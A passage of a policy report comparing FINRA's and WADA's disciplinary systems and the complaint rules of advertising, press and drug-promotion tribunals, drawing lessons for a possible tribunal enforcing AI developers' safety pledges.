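A broker must appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council before going to the SEC, which otherwise dismisses the appeal. The broker then has 30 days to apply to the SEC (Federal Register, 2025). FINRA's board can also choose to review the council's decision. If a firm ignores the complaint, a hearing officer decides the case alone, and an expulsion can take effect without waiting for the SEC. For some of the sanctions that an appeal does not automatically suspend, FINRA's adjudicators can give the broker time to request a delay, according to a companion rule filing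 by FINRA (2025).

FINRA has a faster process for simpler defaults, such as failing to pay its fees, ignoring an arbitration award or disobeying a cease-and-desist order. It sends the firm a notice, and the firm can lose its membership within seven to 21 days unless it complies or asks for a hearing. A firm that loses the hearing has no right to appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council and must go directly to the SEC.

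### How often FINRA punishes

FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions in 2024, compared with 610 in 2023 and 808 in 2020, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. In 2024 it ordered $75.6 million in fines and disgorgement (the surrender of improper profits) and $24 million in restitution to customers. It expelled four firms and suspended another four, out of more than 3,000 members.

Most of FINRA's severe penalties fall on individuals. It barred 182 people from the industry that year and suspended 354. An executive who planned a breach could lose their career under FINRA, but may face nothing worse than their employer's anger under the advertising, press and drug tribunals, which rule on companies.

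The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which compiles its own count from FINRA's monthly reports, news releases and databases, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024. Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, and the total including restitution and disgorgement rose by 77% to $154 million, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. A single $26 million fine on the trading company Robinhood accounts for the rise in fines, which would otherwise have fallen by 15%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

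### A case that went to the SEC

Eric Smith founded and ran Consulting Services Support Corp. (CSSC), a financial holding company. He never registered with FINRA, but CSSC owned a brokerage that did. According to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, Smith managed three bond sales and told the brokerage's staff to sell the bonds using documents he had prepared. In the last sale, those documents contained false or misleading statements about CSSC's finances. Four investors invested $130,000.

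A routine examination and investor complaints revealed this. FINRA charged Smith with fraud and other violations, barred him from working with any member firm and ordered him to repay the $130,000. The SEC upheld both sanctions.

Smith then took his case to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He did not dispute FINRA's findings, but argued mainly that a private body could not discipline somebody who had never joined it. The court disagreed, because Smith controlled a firm that had joined. The PMCPA had no such authority over the training company in the Novo Nordisk case. An AI tribunal would need rules for similar situations, since a developer may belong to a parent company that never signed the tribunal's code.

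Smith had a better argument, but he raised it too late. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a man the SEC had fined for fraud was entitled to a jury. Smith told the Sixth Circuit that he should have had one too. In *Sixth Circuit Upholds FINRA Jurisdiction Over Unregistered Broker-Dealer Controllers*, Elder reports that the judges acknowledged a possible violation of that right but left the sanctions in place. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), they held that Smith had forfeited the argument by not making it to the SEC. Another broker could now make it there in time.

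### The private nondelegation doctrine and Alpine

Most legal attacks on FINRA concern its private status. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a principle of US constitutional law, a private body may not use government power without adequate government supervision. Private experts can help an agency, but the agency must stay in charge. Courts disagree about how much control the agency needs and whether it must exercise that control before a penalty takes effect.

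In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. It also issued a cease-and-desist order, which it later accused Alpine of disobeying. FINRA then used a faster procedure to try to expel the firm. An expulsion under that procedure would have taken effect at once, and the SEC would have reviewed it only afterwards, when Alpine might already have been out of business. Alpine asked a federal court to stop the case.

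In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, decided that this arrangement was probably unconstitutional. It let the proceedings continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time for requesting review had run out. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) points out that the ruling was narrow, because the judges saw no problem with enforcing an expulsion that the SEC had already approved. The ruling was also preliminary, so it did not settle whether FINRA's structure was lawful.

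Two of the three judges joined that opinion. The dissenting judge wanted to go further, because the SEC does not control whom FINRA investigates, whom it prosecutes or how it initially rules. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* summarises both opinions. Ryan (2026) similarly objects to the lack of supervision over private investigators and prosecutors. SEC review cannot undo the cost of an investigation, and a small firm may settle a weak case against it because it cannot afford the defence.

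Alpine wanted the Supreme Court to hear its broader challenge. The Justice Department called the case an "especially poor vehicle" because Alpine had already obtained relief, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The Court declined on June 2, 2025, and the same day FINRA filed a rule that made expulsions wait for SEC review. The rule covered ordinary disciplinary cases as well as the faster procedure at issue in Alpine's case. The SEC has since put the expulsion of a crowdfunding website on hold, citing the Alpine ruling and the new rules, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member* reports.

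Alpine's suit returned to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on April 23, 2026. She found that FINRA was a private organisation and that the SEC had ample control over it. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules and change how FINRA applies them in any given case. Alpine also claimed a right to a jury, but Howell ruled that it had to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal.

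Howell relied heavily on SEC review. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar challenges, calls that review "symbolic at best". Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports his argument that the SEC works from an incomplete record because FINRA's procedures give brokers fewer chances than a court would to present evidence. Smith's case does little to support that criticism, since he did not dispute FINRA's findings. But an incomplete record would be a serious problem for a broker whose defence depended on documents that only an outsider held.

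### Private for some purposes

The finding that FINRA is private also helps it, because the US Constitution restrains only the government and the few private bodies that courts treat as part of it. In August 2026 a FINRA hearing officer rejected a broker's claim that the proceedings violated the constitutional right to due process. FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026) explains that the broker would first have had to show that FINRA was a "state actor". For the same reason, courts have generally not let brokers use the constitutional right to silence to resist FINRA's demands for testimony.

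Federal securities law requires FINRA to follow fair procedures, including giving brokers specific charges and a chance to defend themselves. But FINRA can still use statutory powers while avoiding some of the limits that would bind a government agency. The Cato Institute warns against a regulator that is "private when convenient, governmental when exercising coercive power".

Other critics argue that the Constitution requires the president to have more say over who runs FINRA. The Appointments Clause sets out how officers of the United States are appointed, often with Senate confirmation, and FINRA's leaders have not gone through that process. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation uses this argument against both FINRA and proposals to copy it for AI. Howell rejected the argument, reasoning that FINRA's staff are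 not government officers because FINRA grew out of an association that brokers set up. The foundation has repeated the argument to the D.C. Circuit in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur* (Andrews and Morgan, 2026), asking the court to cancel an SEC order against William Kielczewski, the broker who brought the case.

### The horseracing authority

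In 2020 Congress modeled a new regulator, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, on the Maloney Act. The Authority writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the FTC, the agency to which NAD refers advertisers.

At first the FTC could not reject the Authority's rules just because it disagreed with them. When people objected to a rule about which horseshoes were allowed in races, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC the same power to change the Authority's rules that the SEC has over FINRA's, which satisfied the court.

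Enforcement was harder to fix. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Authority's enforcement powers violated the private nondelegation doctrine. Duncan (2026) wrote for the court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's permission. The FTC could review a penalty later, but Duncan thought this was too late. He compared the Authority to a private group of car enthusiasts who stop speeding drivers and write tickets. The group would still be enforcing the law even if the mayor could cancel a ticket.

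One of his real examples shows why later review may never happen. Investigators working for the Authority searched a woman's barn and her mother's car for banned substances. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She appealed but later settled, so the FTC did not rule on the penalty.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority was subordinate to the FTC because it lacked the final say over rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) describes a continuing split between the appeals courts, which makes the Supreme Court more likely to take up the issue.

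Duncan's reasoning could also threaten FINRA. Making expulsions wait for SEC review would not satisfy a court that objected to private bodies investigating and prosecuting at all. But the SEC has more control over FINRA than the FTC has over the Authority. The SEC can bring its own cases against brokers, take away FINRA's enforcement duties and remove its directors for misconduct. FINRA would therefore have a better defence than the Authority, though perhaps not a winning one in the Fifth Circuit.

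### Capture, secrecy and missed frauds

Thomas names capture by the industry as one of the main criticisms of supervised self-regulation. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors by only two, and the firms it judges provide its income. Executives of small firms, however, complain that FINRA targets them because they lack the money and influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). The fine on Robinhood shows that FINRA sometimes punishes large companies too, although Robinhood could pay $26 million much more easily than a small firm could survive losing its licence to trade.

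The falling number of cases also worries people who think FINRA is too lenient. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) notes a steady fall over the past decade and connects the latest drop with the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. If that connection is real, a change of government can weaken enforcement at a nominally private body, which is a disadvantage of compulsory membership and public supervision. FINRA replies that its count of formal actions leaves out the many investigations it resolves informally, and that it prioritizes cases in which customers were harmed.

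FINRA is also less open than a court. Its disciplinary hearings are normally closed, and the federal freedom-of-information law does not apply to it. But it publishes decisions and settlements, and anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history for free. The SEC inspects FINRA, and Congress requires its own auditors to review the SEC's supervision every three years.

Like the PMCPA, FINRA has a financial incentive to find breaches, because it keeps the fines. It publishes an annual account of how it spends them. The *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* includes $27.7 million for improving FINRA's regulatory systems, including $10.4 million for tools that examiners use. These accounts let outsiders see that the money went to projects, but FINRA still benefits from having it.

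The most damaging criticism of FINRA is that it failed to stop two frauds. FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage before his scheme collapsed in December 2008. Allen Stanford sold investors billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit through another member firm. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that examiners had missed warning signs in both cases, and that several people had warned the regulator about Stanford between 2003 and 2005.

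FINRA said that Madoff had run the fraud through his investment-advice business, over which it had no authority. It then set up an office to detect fraud. The SEC did have authority over investment advisers, but it also missed the fraud despite detailed complaints, and it changed how it handled tips in response. FINRA's powers to compel evidence were of little use when its examiners were looking at the wrong part of Madoff's company. A tribunal for AI safety pledges could similarly miss broken pledges if it had authority only over publicly released models, since a developer may use its most dangerous models internally for months.

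### What a voluntary tribunal cannot copy

A broker who refuses FINRA's demands for documents can lose the right to work in the industry. A voluntary AI tribunal could copy FINRA's hearing panels and appeals, elect a board with a majority of outsiders, and require members to agree by contract to hand over documents. But if its worst penalty was expulsion, a developer that had skipped a promised safety test might accept expulsion rather than hand over damaging records, and continue to sell its models.

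Before membership became compulsory, the brokers' association used trading discounts to make staying out expensive. An AI tribunal might create similar pressure if large customers bought only from its members, although an agreement among competitors to shut out a rival could raise antitrust problems. This pressure would also be weaker than a legal ban, because a developer whose model was clearly better than the alternatives could probably find customers who did not care whether the developer was a member.

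The SEC has to consider a proper appeal from a FINRA sanction, whereas the FTC can ignore a referral from NAD. Public review also protects the accused, because a broker who thinks FINRA's panel favoured a competitor can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. A voluntary tribunal could hire retired judges to hear appeals, but their authority would come from the same contract as the tribunal's.

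A voluntary tribunal would avoid FINRA's constitutional troubles, at least if the government had given it no power. NAD can criticise an advertisement without prior approval from the SEC or anyone else. If Congress gave an AI tribunal the power to exclude developers from the market, the *Alpine* ruling suggests that a public agency would have to review an exclusion before it took effect. The delay would protect a wrongly expelled firm, but people could keep using a dangerous model already on sale during the review unless the agency had its own power to suspend it.

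## How does anti-doping judge organisations that break its code?

When the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accuses an organisation of breaking its code and the organisation disputes this, WADA has to prove the accusation to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland. Unlike FINRA, which employs the hearing officers who lead its disciplinary panels, WADA cannot decide the case itself.

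The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private Swiss foundation set up in 1999. Governments and the Olympic movement each pay about half of its budget. It maintains the World Anti-Doping Code, whose signatories include the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the international federations that run each sport, and national anti-doping agencies. Cases against individual athletes follow a different procedure from cases against signatories.

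### From audit to formal accusation

WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025) sets out the procedure. This version takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the 2024 version has the same main stages, according to a comparison by WADA.

WADA sends signatories questionnaires, audits them, checks the test records they enter in its database and follows up tips from whistleblowers. Ignoring a questionnaire or refusing an audit is itself a breach of the code. When WADA's staff find a breach, they tell the signatory what to correct and give it up to three, six or nine months, depending on how serious the breach is. If the signatory misses the deadline, it gets up to three more months.

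The case then goes to the Compliance Review Committee, an independent group whose members must stand aside if they have a conflict of interest. The committee can recommend a final correction period, usually up to four months. So even a signatory with the most serious kind of breach could have ten months to correct it, plus the time the committee takes. In urgent cases WADA can skip most of these steps.

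If the committee finds no valid excuse, it recommends a formal notice with the allegation, the proposed consequences and the conditions for reinstatement. WADA's Executive Committee votes on the recommendation. If it disagrees, it must send the case back once before it can make its own decision. The signatory has 21 days to dispute the notice and must pay 5,000 Swiss francs towards WADA's costs, though WADA can waive this payment. If the signatory does nothing, the rules treat the allegation as admitted.

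In September 2025, for example, WADA alleged that Kenya's anti-doping agency was non-compliant. A 2024 audit had found serious faults in the agency's work, and the agency had not corrected all of them in time.

### Matching the consequences to the breach

WADA classifies each requirement as general, high priority or critical. For a national anti-doping agency, the starting points are:

| Category | Example of a requirement | Time to correct | First consequences | If the breach continues |
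|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Keep records of anti-doping education | Up to 9 months | Loss of WADA privileges, with outside help and monitoring at the agency's expense | After 12 months, its officials cannot sit on other signatories' boards |
| High priority | Publish the outcome of each case within 20 days | Up to 6 months | A fine, outside supervision, and no new international events for the country | After 24 months, exclusion of the country's athletes from the Games or championships |
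| Critical | Test athletes without warning | Up to 3 months | A fine, outside supervision, and exclusion of the country's officials from the Games | After 12 months, exclusion of its athletes from the Games |

Before excluding athletes, WADA or CAS must consider whether those unaffected by the breach could compete as neutrals. A cover-up makes the consequences significantly heavier. A signatory that corrects the breach before the consequences begin normally avoids them, but if the case has already reached CAS, it may have to pay the costs and make up for any harm.

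An AI tribunal could classify safety pledges in the same way before anyone broke them. Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing its evaluations would probably be a general breach, while releasing a model without running a promised biological-risk test would be a critical one.

### Separating the accuser from the judge

In a disputed case, WADA and the signatory each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to preside. WADA has to prove the breach on the balance of probabilities. The disputed consequences don't begin until CAS orders them, although WADA can ask for temporary measures. CAS decides for itself which consequences are proportionate.

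This arrangement has one body investigate and another rule, whereas the PMCPA, for example, only divides these roles among its own staff. But the outside body rules only if the signatory disputes the notice. A small agency that cannot afford lawyers may accept WADA's proposals without any outside judge having examined the evidence.

WADA also writes the rules it enforces, and its Executive Committee can declare a new requirement critical in exceptional cases. WADA relied on a specially imposed condition in its case against Russia.

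### The Moscow laboratory data

WADA declared the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) non-compliant in November 2015, after an investigation found widespread doping in Russian athletics. The Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren reported in 2016, after a second investigation, that the Moscow laboratory had hidden positive tests under the direction of the sports ministry. WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that WADA received the laboratory's authentic data for 2011 to 2015, which could help identify athletes who had cheated.

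WADA copied the data in January 2019. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) decision *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), WADA's investigators found that somebody had deleted and altered records before its team arrived, and had continued while the team was making its copy. They also found fabricated messages blaming Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director and the main whistleblower, for an extortion scheme. The CAS panel concluded that the Russian authorities had tried "to cover up the cover-up".

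WADA accused RUSADA only of failing to deliver authentic data. WADA (2021) explains in a legal note that it could not bring a case about the original doping scheme because the compliance standard, which took effect in April 2018, did not apply to earlier conduct. A new AI tribunal would probably have the same problem with pledges that developers broke before it existed. It could still require developers to preserve their old test records and punish any that destroyed them.

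RUSADA argued that routine maintenance and unstable systems explained the changes, but the panel rejected this on the evidence. RUSADA also argued that it could not be responsible for a laboratory it did not control, which Russian investigators had sealed as a crime scene. The panel rejected this too, because the rules made RUSADA answerable for the result, whoever had caused the failure. Otherwise, a government could tamper with the evidence and its anti-doping agency could avoid responsibility by saying it had no control.

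This was hard on RUSADA, since WADA never alleged that the agency itself had altered the data. But the Russian government had not signed the code, so WADA could act against it only through RUSADA. Strict responsibility would be easier to justify for an AI developer whose contractor lost the records of a safety test, because the developer chose the contractor.

### Why CAS halved the four years

WADA's Executive Committee unanimously adopted the review committee's recommendations in December 2019. RUSADA disputed them, and the panel issued its award on December 17, 2020.

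| | What WADA sought | What CAS ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | Two years |
| Events | Olympic and Paralympic Games, Youth Olympics, world championships and other major multi-sport events | Olympic and Paralympic Games and world championships |
| Athletes | Neutral status, and only for those who could show that the breach did not implicate them | Neutral status, without having to show this |
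| Uniforms | Strict limits on national symbols | No flag, but national colours allowed, and the name "Russia" if "neutral athlete" was equally prominent |
| Russian officials | A ban on a very broad group of government officials, and on leaders of the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees | A ban on a narrower group of government officials only |
| Fine | The lower of $100,000 and 10% of RUSADA's 2019 income | The same |

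The panel agreed that the breach "could hardly be more serious" and that the rules allowed a four-year penalty. But the standard restrictions for a critical breach lasted one year or until the next edition of the event, and the panel had to weigh the combined effect of all its orders. WADA had also said it wanted to cover only one summer and one winter Games. A two-year penalty covered both, because the pandemic had moved the Tokyo Games to 2021 and the Beijing Winter Games followed in February 2022.

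The panel thought it would be an excessive burden to require athletes to show that the breach did not implicate them, because this would have meant searching at least 23 terabytes of data. It exempted the Youth Olympics because those competitors were very unlikely to have taken part in the old scheme.

WADA complained that the panel had not fully explained its leniency. The complaint is partly fair, since the award lists the panel's considerations without showing why they led to two years and not three. The panel also had doubts about WADA's reasoning. WADA's review committee had produced its 26-page recommendation four days after receiving the last expert report, which suggested to the panel that proportionality might not have been the committee's main concern.

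The case was also expensive. WADA's investigators spent at least 6,000 hours on the data, and CAS ordered RUSADA to pay $1.27 million towards the investigation. The panel received more than 48,000 pages of submissions and evidence. An AI tribunal that suspected a developer of altering its test logs would have to fund similar work before it knew whether it could recover the cost.

### What followed

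Russian athletes competed in Tokyo and Beijing under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee. This looked much like a national team to many viewers, so the penalty probably embarrassed the Russian authorities less than WADA had intended. The panel also acknowledged that, because of the deletions, nobody would ever know how many cheats had escaped detection.

RUSADA's reforming director, Yuriy Ganus, lost his job in August 2020, before the award. The official reason was that he had spent too much on taxis. Play the Game (2020), a Danish initiative on ethics in sport, recounts that Ganus had spoken publicly about faults in the Russian system and was reluctant to appeal against WADA's sanctions.

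The restrictions ended in December 2022, but RUSADA still had to meet separate conditions for reinstatement. In 2023 WADA newly alleged that Russian sports law did not match the code, and RUSADA disputed that too. The IOC provisionally lifted its own suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee in July 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IOC lifts Russia suspension, athletes to return to international competitions* (2026). That suspension arose from the war in Ukraine, so lifting it did not settle whether RUSADA complied with the code.

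### Is CAS independent, and who reviews it?

The IOC created CAS in 1984. A separate foundation has run it since 1994, but sports bodies help pay for it and choose many members of the council that governs it. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that CAS was independent enough to judge a speed skater's doping case, but that it should have given her a public hearing. Two judges dissented, partly because of the sports bodies' influence.

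In compliance cases, the presiding arbitrator must come from a special list, and CAS does not disclose how it compiles that list. The panel in the Russian case ruled that this secrecy did not make the arbitrators biased. That may be correct, but the panel was ruling on its own court's arrangements. CAS could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing its selection criteria.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court can overturn a CAS award, but only on narrow grounds such as an unfair procedure. On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that this limited review was not always enough. In that case, FIFA, football's world governing body, had punished the Belgian club RFC Seraing for selling an investment company a share in its players' transfer value. CAS and the Swiss court had both upheld the punishment.

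The EU court ruled that national courts in the EU must be able to examine in depth whether a CAS award is consistent with EU public policy, the most basic principles of EU law. Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals* reports that the court ruled this way because sports bodies generally impose arbitration on athletes and clubs. White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* explains that compulsory arbitration may still be legitimate if courts can review the result.

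The *Seraing* ruling applies to disputes linked to sport as an economic activity in the EU, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration*. A professional athlete excluded from a championship could probably rely on it more easily than a national anti-doping agency could. The Russian athletes had argued that WADA's proposed restrictions broke European competition law, but CAS dismissed the argument. After *Seraing*, athletes in their position might persuade an EU court to reconsider the argument.

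The EU court's reasoning could matter for an AI tribunal that sent its disputes to private arbitration. A developer that joined freely would have a weak complaint about not getting a full court hearing, but one that had to join to sell to major customers could more plausibly argue that it had no real choice.

### Who holds WADA to account?

Outside arbitration does not help if the accuser decides not to bring a case. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug in early 2021. China's anti-doping agency accepted that a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food and did not charge them. WADA could have appealed to CAS, but it did not think it could disprove the explanation. The public learned about the tests only in April 2024, from *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

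WADA asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. He found no sign of favouritism and considered the decision not to appeal reasonable. American critics objected that WADA had chosen its own reviewer and set the questions. Their objection was fair, because the compliance procedure covers WADA's signatories but not WADA itself.

The US government responded by withholding its dues. Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, reports that it has left $11.4 million unpaid since 2023 and that WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk. WADA has approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027. Russia has not paid either, and the missing money is affecting research and other programmes, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). Withholding money may force WADA to listen, but a government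 could use the same threat to protect its own athletes.

In September 2026 WADA's Executive Committee approved another rule that the United States opposed. 相 (2026), in *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition*, reports that from 2027 a host country's anti-doping agency will not help choose which athletes to test at the Olympics. Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) explains that WADA wanted to avoid real or apparent bias towards the host's athletes. The rule is sensible, but the next Summer Games are in Los Angeles, so American officials may suspect that WADA aimed it at the United States.

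### Why signatories stay

A national agency that left the system would risk its country's place at the Olympics. An international federation could lose its sport's place there, along with its IOC funding. If an agency fails to correct a critical breach within a year, the standard consequences also include recommending that public authorities withhold its funding. This is a serious threat because most national agencies depend on government money.

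Organisations that do not need the Olympics have less reason to sign the code. The National Football League and Major League Baseball have not signed it, and they run their own drug-testing programmes.

WADA can leave it to its signatories to carry out an exclusion, because each promises in advance to apply final rulings against the others. A signatory that refuses commits a critical breach of its own. WADA's power to exclude comes largely from this network of contracts, whereas FINRA's power to exclude brokers comes from federal law. An AI tribunal without legal powers could try something similar by asking cloud providers and large customers to agree in advance to act on its rulings.

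## Who may bring a complaint?

The advertising, press and drug tribunals give outsiders at least some standing, meaning a right to bring a complaint and have it decided. Outsiders have no standing at FINRA or WADA, where anyone can send a tip but officials decide whether to open a case. FINRA files far fewer disciplinary actions than it receives investor complaints.

| Tribunal | Who may complain | Main filters | Can it act without a complaint? |
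|---|---|---|---|
| NAD (US advertising) | Anyone, except a law firm acting for a client it will not name | Fees for companies; no claims already before a court | Yes |
| ASA (UK advertising) | Anyone | Three months; three points per complaint; rivals must write to the advertiser first | Yes |
| IPSO (UK press) | People directly affected, representative groups, and anyone correcting a significant inaccuracy; no member against another | Four months, or up to 12 if the article is still online | Yes, within narrow limits |
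| Impress (UK press) | The same three groups, under the Royal Charter | A public-interest test for representative groups | Yes |
| PMCPA (UK drug promotion) | Anyone | Two years; rivals must offer talks first and pay if they lose | Yes |
| FINRA | Nobody outside FINRA, though anyone can report a broker | Staff choose which reports to pursue | Yes |
| WADA | Nobody outside WADA, though anyone can report a signatory | Staff and committees choose | Yes |

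### Who actually complains?

Consumers can complain to NAD for free, which BBB National Programs confirmed in *NAD/NARB Filing Fees to Increase, Effective Feb. 1, 2016* when companies' fees rose. But none of the 143 cases NAD closed in 2025 came from a consumer, according to BBB National Programs. Competitors brought 106, NAD opened 34 itself, and NAD classed the other three as public-interest cases. Animal Partisan, an animal-protection group, brought one of the three against Certified Angus Beef and lost. A bottled-water trade association and a cookware makers' association appear to have brought the other two, judging from the list of cases.

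Competitors supply the National Advertising Division (NAD) with money and evidence, and in return they largely choose what it examines. They probably have this role because bringing a challenge takes effort. A challenger has to identify every claim it disputes, and it will do better with product tests and consumer surveys. A telephone company will pay for those to stop a rival's campaign, but a customer who overpaid by ten dollars won't. NAD has to rely on its own monitoring to find misleading advertisements that don't take sales from a rival.

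The ASA receives tens of thousands of complaints a year, so it has to choose which deserve attention, and it formally investigates only a small share. The New Weather Institute (2025), a campaign group, quotes a 2023 reply in which the ASA declined formal action on an advertisement because it was in unpaid space and few people had seen it. Open standing still has practical results. ASA and CAP report that companies amended or removed 22,383 advertisements through the ASA's work in 2025.

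The PMCPA publishes the best figures on how different kinds of complainants fare. The table covers complaints about drug companies that the PMCPA received in 2025, and groups complainants by how they described themselves.

| Complainant | Complaints | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rival company | 10 | 9 |
| Health professional, identity verified | 18 | 15 |
| Health professional, not verified | 74 | 46 |
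| Member of the public | 40 | 12 |
| Current or former staff or contractor | 13 | 2 |

Rivals do well partly because the rules make them prepare. Under the PMCPA's *Actions on Complaints*, a company's complaint must name the clauses at issue and be approved by its chief executive or equivalent. The company must also have offered senior-level talks with its rival, unless it alleges that the rival broke an undertaking to the PMCPA. Members of the public face none of these requirements, so more of their complaints arrive without evidence.

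The result for staff is more worrying, although 13 complaints are too few to prove much. The PMCPA took forward 23 cases from current and former staff and contractors in 2023, six in 2024 and two in 2025. Some insiders may now describe themselves as something else, but a tribunal that hopes to learn about hidden misconduct should find out why fewer are coming forward.

### Fees, deadlines and lawsuits

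NAD charges companies a fee before it hears their complaints, and refunds half if it closes the case without a decision for any reason except the parties' agreement. According to its annual report, the PMCPA charges a company only if its complaint fails, and never charges individuals. The PMCPA's approach seems better for safety complaints because it discourages weak allegations by rivals without requiring a small company with strong evidence to pay thousands of dollars first.

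Deadlines keep tribunals from having to hear old grievances. An earlier edition of the ASA's complaint procedures gave complainants three months from an advertisement's appearance, except in exceptional circumstances. Since June 2025 the PMCPA has piloted a two-year limit, with six months for social media activity and an exception for matters such as patient safety. By August 2026 it had rejected three complaints under the policy. It now wants to make the policy permanent, but apply the six-month limit only to the personal social media accounts of company staff. Three months would be far too short for AI safety pledges, because a skipped test might come to light only when an employee left the company a year later. The period could instead start when the complainant could reasonably have discovered the breach.

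Tribunals also differ in how they handle parallel lawsuits. NAD closes a case if the disputed claim comes before a court, even halfway through its review, so a lawsuit can end a case that the advertiser was losing. The PMCPA may delay a complaint while an employment tribunal considers essentially the same facts, which could hurt a whistleblower who is also suing over a dismissal. IPSO may hear a complaint even if a lawsuit might follow.

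BBB National Programs states that NAD can also refuse or drop a case if either side publicises it. This rule would trouble campaigners more than companies. A company can easily accept silence in exchange for a ruling, but a campaign group would be giving up publicity, its main source of influence, and might reasonably issue a press release instead.

### What IPSO never examines

Suppose a newspaper harasses a grieving family at a funeral, and a reader who has never met them complains. IPSO's *Regulations* (2024) let strangers complain about significant inaccuracies, but a complaint about intrusion or discrimination normally has to come from someone directly affected. Johnson defends this rule on behalf of IPSO in *Understanding third-party complaints*, arguing that the family may not want an investigation and that only they can say whether a private apology would satisfy them. They can appoint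 someone to complain for them.

That is a good reason to respect a family that has chosen silence, but it is less convincing if the family is too frightened or exhausted to choose. IPSO's board can open an inquiry without a complaint, but for most of the code the board must be unanimous and the alleged breach must be serious. If the people affected seem able to complain, the board also needs compelling reasons why they won't. It cannot open an inquiry into inaccuracy without a complaint.

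A representative group can sometimes complain when the person affected does not. It has to show IPSO whom it represents and how, why the alleged breach is significant, and why a ruling would serve the public interest. The column in *The Sun* about the Duchess of Sussex drew more than 25,000 complaints, but none from her. IPSO examined it for discrimination because two women's organisations, the Fawcett Society and the WILDE Foundation, complained. Without them, the other complaints would probably not have led to a ruling on discrimination.

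The regulations also bar one member publisher from complaining about another. This prevents newspapers from using IPSO to pursue feuds, but it excludes people who know how the business works. A member newspaper that discovered phone hacking at a competitor could not lodge a complaint, though it could print the story or suggest that IPSO's board open an inquiry.

IPSO's requirement of direct harm would work badly for AI safety pledges. If a developer releases a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can claim personal harm unless an attack follows. A tribunal that heard only direct victims therefore couldn't act until after the kind of attack the pledge was meant to prevent. IPSO's rule for accuracy complaints is more useful, because it would let any outsider challenge a published statement that the tests took place.

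### Staff and outside evaluators

A developer's staff are the most likely to know that it broke a pledge, because they can see whether a test happened, when it finished and who overruled the result. They also have the most to lose by complaining. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

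Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the statute. It covers employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, so the protection should extend to a covered employee who reports that the company ignored one. But the law protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, not to a private tribunal. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and extends to contractors and former staff, but it too mainly protects reports within the company or to public authorities.

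An AI tribunal would therefore have to protect complainants by contract. Members could promise not to retaliate against anyone who brought it evidence, and to waive confidentiality terms that would prevent them from doing so. Anonymity alone would be unreliable. The PMCPA does not give a complainant's name to the company, but it does disclose that the complainant is an employee or former employee. If it needs to share identifying details and the complainant refuses, it may drop the case. The complaint itself could also identify its source, since perhaps only five people at a developer would know that a particular test had never been run.

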